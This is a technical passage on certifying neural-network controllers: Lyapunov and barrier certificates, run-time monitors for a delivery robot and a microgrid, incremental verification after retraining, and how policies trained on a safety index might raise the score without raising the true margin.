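A proof must account for everything the network might do. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. For a tanh neuron with input *v*, the output *w* lies between 0 and *v*. This bound is too loose for a proof about the reactor, because it also allows a controller that does nothing.

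Restricting the input gives a tighter bound. If *v* stays between −2.4 and 2.4 (a deviation of up to 24 °C), the output lies between 0.41*v* and *v*. The controller then removes between 20.5% and 50% of the deviation at each step. With the 20% growth included, the next deviation is between 70% and 99.5% of the present one, so the deviation always shrinks.

For a neuron whose output lies between α*v* and β*v*, the two lines together form a quadratic constraint:

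$$(w-\alpha v)(\beta v-w)\ge 0.$$

To prove stability for a linear plant and a network with many neurons, a solver looks for a matrix *P* and non-negative multipliers λ<sub>i</sub> such that

$$V\big(x(k+1)\big)-V\big(x(k)\big)+\sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_i-\alpha_i v_i)(\beta_i v_i-w_i) < 0$$

for all values of the states and neuron outputs except all zeros. For the real network, the sum cannot be negative, so *V* must fall. The full method has four steps:

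1. The engineer chooses a range for the inputs to the first layer, and a program works out the resulting ranges for later layers.
2. The program calculates the slopes α<sub>i</sub> and β<sub>i</sub> for each neuron over its range.
3. The solver finds *P* and the multipliers. It also requires that every state in the ellipsoid keep the first layer's inputs within the chosen range.
4. The ellipsoid *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1 is the proven region, so *c* is 1.

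The requirement in step 3 ensures that the slopes used in the proof are valid. Because the system never leaves the ellipsoid, the neurons stay within the ranges for which the program calculated the slopes.

Yin and colleagues tested a network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning to keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kg, is 0.5 m long and has a motor limited to 0.7 N m. They used similar constraints for the motor's limit and the nonlinear effect of gravity. Their analysis assumed that the pendulum stays within 0.73 radians (42 degrees) of upright, and the ellipsoid they computed confirmed this. By these figures, the motor can hold the pendulum still up to about 72 degrees from upright. The proven region therefore leaves out some states from which a better controller or a tighter proof might guarantee recovery.

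The constraints treat each neuron's slope as independent, so they allow combinations of outputs that the real network cannot produce. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses conditions that are conservative in the same way so that a solver can handle them. Yin and colleagues reduce this conservatism by adding a constraint that links each neuron's outputs at successive steps, but this adds one variable per neuron to the matrix and lengthens the computation.

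### A certified frequency controller for a microgrid

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, applied quadratic constraints during training. Their networks control when wind turbines release extra power after a sudden rise in load. An optimiser first computed the smallest adequate response to each of many disturbances, and the networks learned to imitate those responses. Training alternated between improving the imitation and satisfying a stability condition, using a linear model with four state variables.

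Kamal and colleagues tested the result in a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. The frequency had to stay above 59.5 Hz. When the load rose by 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the learned controller and to about 59.5 Hz with it.

The controller lets the frequency fall almost to the limit by design, because the optimiser it imitates uses as little turbine power as possible. On the simpler model, small imitation errors pushed some runs slightly below 59.5 Hz. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit to leave a margin for such errors.

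The stability certificate shows that the simplified model returns to its target, but not how far the frequency falls on the way, so it does not measure this margin. Keeping the first dip within the limit does not guarantee stability either, so an operator needs a separate reading for each limit. In another test, a linear controller trained without stability conditions kept the first frequency dip within the limit, but the frequency then began to swing more and more widely.

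### Neural barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters a forbidden set, without requiring it to settle anywhere. It is a function *B* with three properties:

- *B* is zero or negative at every possible starting state.
- *B* is positive at every forbidden state.
- Wherever *B* is zero, it falls as the system moves.

To reach a forbidden state, the system would have to cross from negative to positive values of *B*, and the third property rules this out. The system can therefore reach only states where *B* is zero or negative. This certificate covers the commands that the controller actually issues, whereas a control barrier function requires only that some safe command exist.

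Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, note that checking a proposed certificate is often quick, but finding one is much harder. They use a program called FOSSIL to find many certificates in advance, each for a different set of starting states. A second neural network learns from these examples to propose a certificate for a new starting set. During operation, a solver checks the proposal by searching for a state that breaks one of the three properties. The certificate is valid if the solver proves that no such state exists.

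In an autonomous driving example, this method raised the success rate from 78%, with FOSSIL alone, to 99%, and required 10 hours of training on a standard laptop. If the vehicle has no valid certificate when the time limit expires, it stops. The guarantee applies only while the vehicle stays inside a working region, which the program builds from simulations.

The proposing network doesn't have to be reliable, because the solver checks everything it proposes. If the driving policy changes and the solver uses the new policy, outdated proposals should fail more often, but the solver would not accept a false one. Retraining the policy would therefore cause more emergency stops until the proposing network is retrained too.

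### Safe regions assembled at run time

A certificate can instead cover the backup controller that takes over from the learned one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The backup is a simple steering rule. A monitor predicts where the learned controller's command will take the robot and checks whether the backup could still recover from there.

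Whether the backup can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. Jäger and colleagues therefore divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a safe region for each in advance. For each range, a program splits the states into small cells and keeps those from which the robot provably stays within 1 m of the path and reaches a stable region around it. During operation, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and accepts only states that are safe for every curvature the robot might meet while recovering. On a gentle bend, it can ignore the restrictions that apply only to sharp ones.

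The offline calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup rule. Moving the proof offline made the online check fast. In 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the monitor took 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms of the 50 ms control period. However, the proof used a simplified model without wheel slip or motor delay.

Jäger and colleagues deliberately gave the robot faulty commands and varied the monitor's look-ahead. On the simplified model, a look-ahead of one control step kept the robot within 0.98 m of the path in all 4,000 runs. The table shows the largest deviation in a more realistic simulation and on the real robot.

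| Look-ahead | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

On the real robot, only the longest look-ahead kept every run within the 1 m limit. That look-ahead comes from testing and is not part of the proof. Jäger and colleagues propose including slip and delay in the offline calculation instead.

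A neural network trained on recordings of a human driver then drove the robot around an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 s. Over three runs the largest deviation was 0.41 m, and the backup took over about once per run, not counting takeovers at the start and end of the track. Retraining this network would not affect the certificate, because the proof covers only the backup. The 100-minute calculation has to run again only if the backup rule, the robot or the range of curvatures changes.

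The monitor reports only whether the backup can still recover the robot. A designer could turn this into a margin measured in seconds by testing several look-ahead times and reporting the longest one that still leads to a safe state. This margin would assume that the current command continues until the backup takes over.

### What an update invalidates

A certificate that covers the learned policy itself applies to only one set of weights. If retraining makes the reactor's controller gentler, so that it removes 4 tanh(*x*/10) degrees per step instead of 5 tanh(*x*/10), it can recover only from deviations below 19.2 °C, and *c* should be 367 instead of 607.

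At a deviation of 20 °C, a monitor that still uses the old certificate reports a margin of 4.6 °C, but the reactor has begun to run away, and the deviation rises to 20.1 °C at the next step. A simple check that *V* falls at every step, as it must under the old proof, would catch this because *V* has just risen. But the check gives no warning at smaller deviations. From 10 °C, the retrained controller brings the deviation down to 9.0 °C, so *V* still falls.

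The old function, *V* = *x*², also works for the new controller with a lower *c*, so the engineer only has to check it against the new weights. For larger systems, reusing the old function saves the search for a new one, although it may give a needlessly small region under the new policy.

### Reusing an earlier proof

Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves a property or finds a counterexample, but it normally starts again after every change to the network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a program that reuses the structure of the earlier proof.

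When its bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases by fixing a neuron as on or off, and it keeps splitting until it has proved every case. IVAN saves the resulting tree of cases. For the updated network, it skips the attempts that failed last time and starts from the final cases. It also removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds.

In a small example by Ugare and colleagues, verification from scratch requires nine bound calculations. Starting from the old tree's final cases reduces this to five, and removing the unhelpful splits reduces it to three. IVAN proves each remaining case again with the new weights, so its result is as trustworthy as one from scratch. IVAN works only if the updated network has the same architecture as the old one.

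IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than verification from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on ACAS-XU, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The largest gains came on difficult problems. One took 75.5 s from scratch and 1.7 s with IVAN, because the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28. IVAN was slightly slower than verification from scratch on easy problems.

These tests updated the networks by rounding their weights to 16 or 8 bits, which changes a network less than retraining often does. Across five image classifiers, the speed-up was 1.9 to 4.4 times with 16 bits and 1.3 to 2.0 times with the coarser 8 bits. This suggests that the benefit shrinks as the weights change more, so the averages may overstate the speed-up for a retrained policy. Ugare and colleagues also verified each network in isolation, whereas a Lyapunov or barrier proof has to include the plant.

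For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove how large an update the old tree can handle without further splitting. The combined size of the weight changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) must not exceed

$$\delta = \frac{|L|}{\lVert C\rVert\,\eta},$$

where *L* is the lower bound that the old proof achieved, *C* is the list of weights that defines the property, and η is the largest possible length of the list of outputs from the layer before.

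For the braking car, the policy margin is positive if the network always brakes at more than 3.64 m/s². Suppose the old proof guarantees 3.80 m/s², so *L* is 0.16, η is 4 and the length of *C* is 1. The allowed change is then 0.04. An update within this limit can lower the braking by at most 0.16 m/s², so the margin can't become negative. Retraining the last layer so that the car brakes at 3.7 m/s² instead of 4 would exceed the limit and require a new check.

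Other programs save time on repeated questions about a network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses IVAN's idea of starting each question from the previous one's final cases when the two questions differ only slightly. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of on and off neurons it has proved impossible and skips them later. These proofs depend on the network's weights, so the verifier would have to redo them after retraining.

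Whether a check is fast enough depends on how often the policy changes. Bounding the simulated lunar rover's neural network took about 30 minutes. If engineers updated that network once a day and deployed each version immediately, the rover would have no valid margin 2% of the time. With hourly updates, this would rise to 50%, and with updates every ten minutes, each version would be replaced before its check finished. Making the check 2.4 times faster would shorten it to 12.5 minutes. With hourly updates, the rover would then lack a valid margin 21% of the time, but the check would still be too slow for updates every ten minutes.

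An engineer can avoid these gaps by running the old policy under its existing certificate until the new version passes its check. This delays each improvement, and if updates come faster than checks, some versions must be skipped. A certified backup like the delivery robot's also avoids the gaps.

### When two versions can be compared

Engineers can compare the margins of two versions to check whether an update has made the system less safe, but only if both margins are measured to the same limit, in the same units, under the same assumed disturbances and with equally tight bounds.

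Certificates often scale *V* so that *c* equals 1, which makes units easy to overlook. On this scale, the same margin of 0.5 corresponds to a deviation of 17.4 °C with 7.2 °C of room left for the old reactor controller, but a deviation of 13.5 °C with only 5.6 °C left for the retrained one.

Comparing recovery ranges computed under different disturbances can rank two controllers wrongly. If outside heating or cooling can change the temperature by up to 1 °C per step, the old controller can guarantee recovery only from deviations up to 18.9 °C. The retrained controller's range without any disturbance is 19.2 °C. An engineer who compared these two figures would conclude that retraining had slightly improved the controller, although the retrained controller has a smaller range than the old one under any given disturbance.

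A bound's tightness is harder to keep the same. Yin and colleagues point out that the size of the proven region depends directly on the input range the engineer chooses in the first step. A wider range allows a larger region but gives looser slopes. The table shows the effect on the reactor.

| Range assumed in the analysis | Proven range, old controller | Proven range, retrained controller |
|---|---|---|
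| 15 °C | 15 °C | 15 °C |
| 19 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C |
| 24 °C | 24 °C | none |
| 30 °C | none | none |
| True range | 24.6 °C | 19.2 °C |

If an engineer analysed the old controller at 15 °C and the new one at 19 °C, the update would appear to add 4 °C of room, when it actually removed 5.5 °C. Analysed at 30 °C, the old controller appears to have no safe region. Using the same setting for both versions isn't enough, because they look identical at 15 °C or 19 °C. Yin and colleagues suggest trying many settings and keeping the largest region, which makes the comparison fairer if the engineer does it for both versions.

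Simulated failures can sometimes show that a smaller proven range reflects a worse controller, not just a looser bound. If a simulation of the retrained controller starting from 20 °C runs away, the controller's true range must be below 20 °C. The old controller has a proven range of 24 °C, so the update has reduced the margin, however loose the bounds are.

### Training on the measure itself

Rewarding a policy for improving a measure that tracks safety helps only if the true margin rises with the measure.

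The best evidence comes from the grid agent rewarded for damping, whose operating points also tolerated longer short circuits than those of a simpler policy. The reward did not include short-circuit tolerance, so the agent had learned more than how to score well on damping. The result is from simulation and does not concern the distance to voltage collapse.

Training can also raise a proven margin without changing the true one. For example, part of the gain from Shen and Chou's penalty on large reachable sets could come from networks that are easier to bound.

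Kamal and colleagues similarly reward a larger certified region by maximising the logarithm of the determinant of *P*⁻¹, which grows with the volume of the ellipsoid. But the stability condition alone does not fix the ellipsoid's scale. Multiplying all of the certificate's variables by the same number can raise the reward while still satisfying the condition, with no change to the network. The reward therefore measures a real margin only if a further condition fixes the scale, such as Yin and colleagues' requirement that the ellipsoid stay within the assumed input range. The microgrid tests compare the learned controller with no learned controller, so they don't show what this reward contributed.

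For a simple "always" rule, raising the robustness degree of a training run raises the true margin in that run, but the average over many runs can rise while the margin in some of them falls. Suppose the braking car has a margin of 5 m on dry roads, which make up 95% of runs, and 1 m on wet roads. A new policy brakes harder, which raises the dry margin to 8 m but makes the car skid on wet roads and exceed its limit by 2 m. The average robustness degree rises from 4.8 to 7.5 m, so training would favour the new policy even though it breaks the limit on wet roads.

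A policy might also exploit the blind spots of a grid index. The following cases are arguments from the formulas, not results of training experiments:

- **Line collapse proximity index (LCPI).** On a line without resistance, a policy could get a perfect score by cancelling the load's reactive power, even with the line at its maximum load.
- **New LIVES Index (NLI).** On the two-bus line, a policy could keep this index at 1.00 by holding the voltage steady, so it would have no reason to keep reactive capacity in reserve until that capacity ran out.
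- **Loading margin.** Because a higher voltage increases this margin, a policy rewarded only for it could push the voltage up to the level at which plants disconnect.

A policy that raises the voltage moves the system further from voltage collapse but closer to the overvoltage limit. A reward for the loading margin therefore needs to be paired with one for the distance to that limit.

To test for such exploitation, an engineer could train two policies that differ only in whether the reward includes the index, then compare them on measures that neither was trained on. For a voltage controller, these could include the loading margin from a full continuation power flow with reactive limits, and the smallest gap to each plant's disconnection voltage. If the index improves but these measures do not, the policy trained with it has learned to raise the index without making the grid safer.
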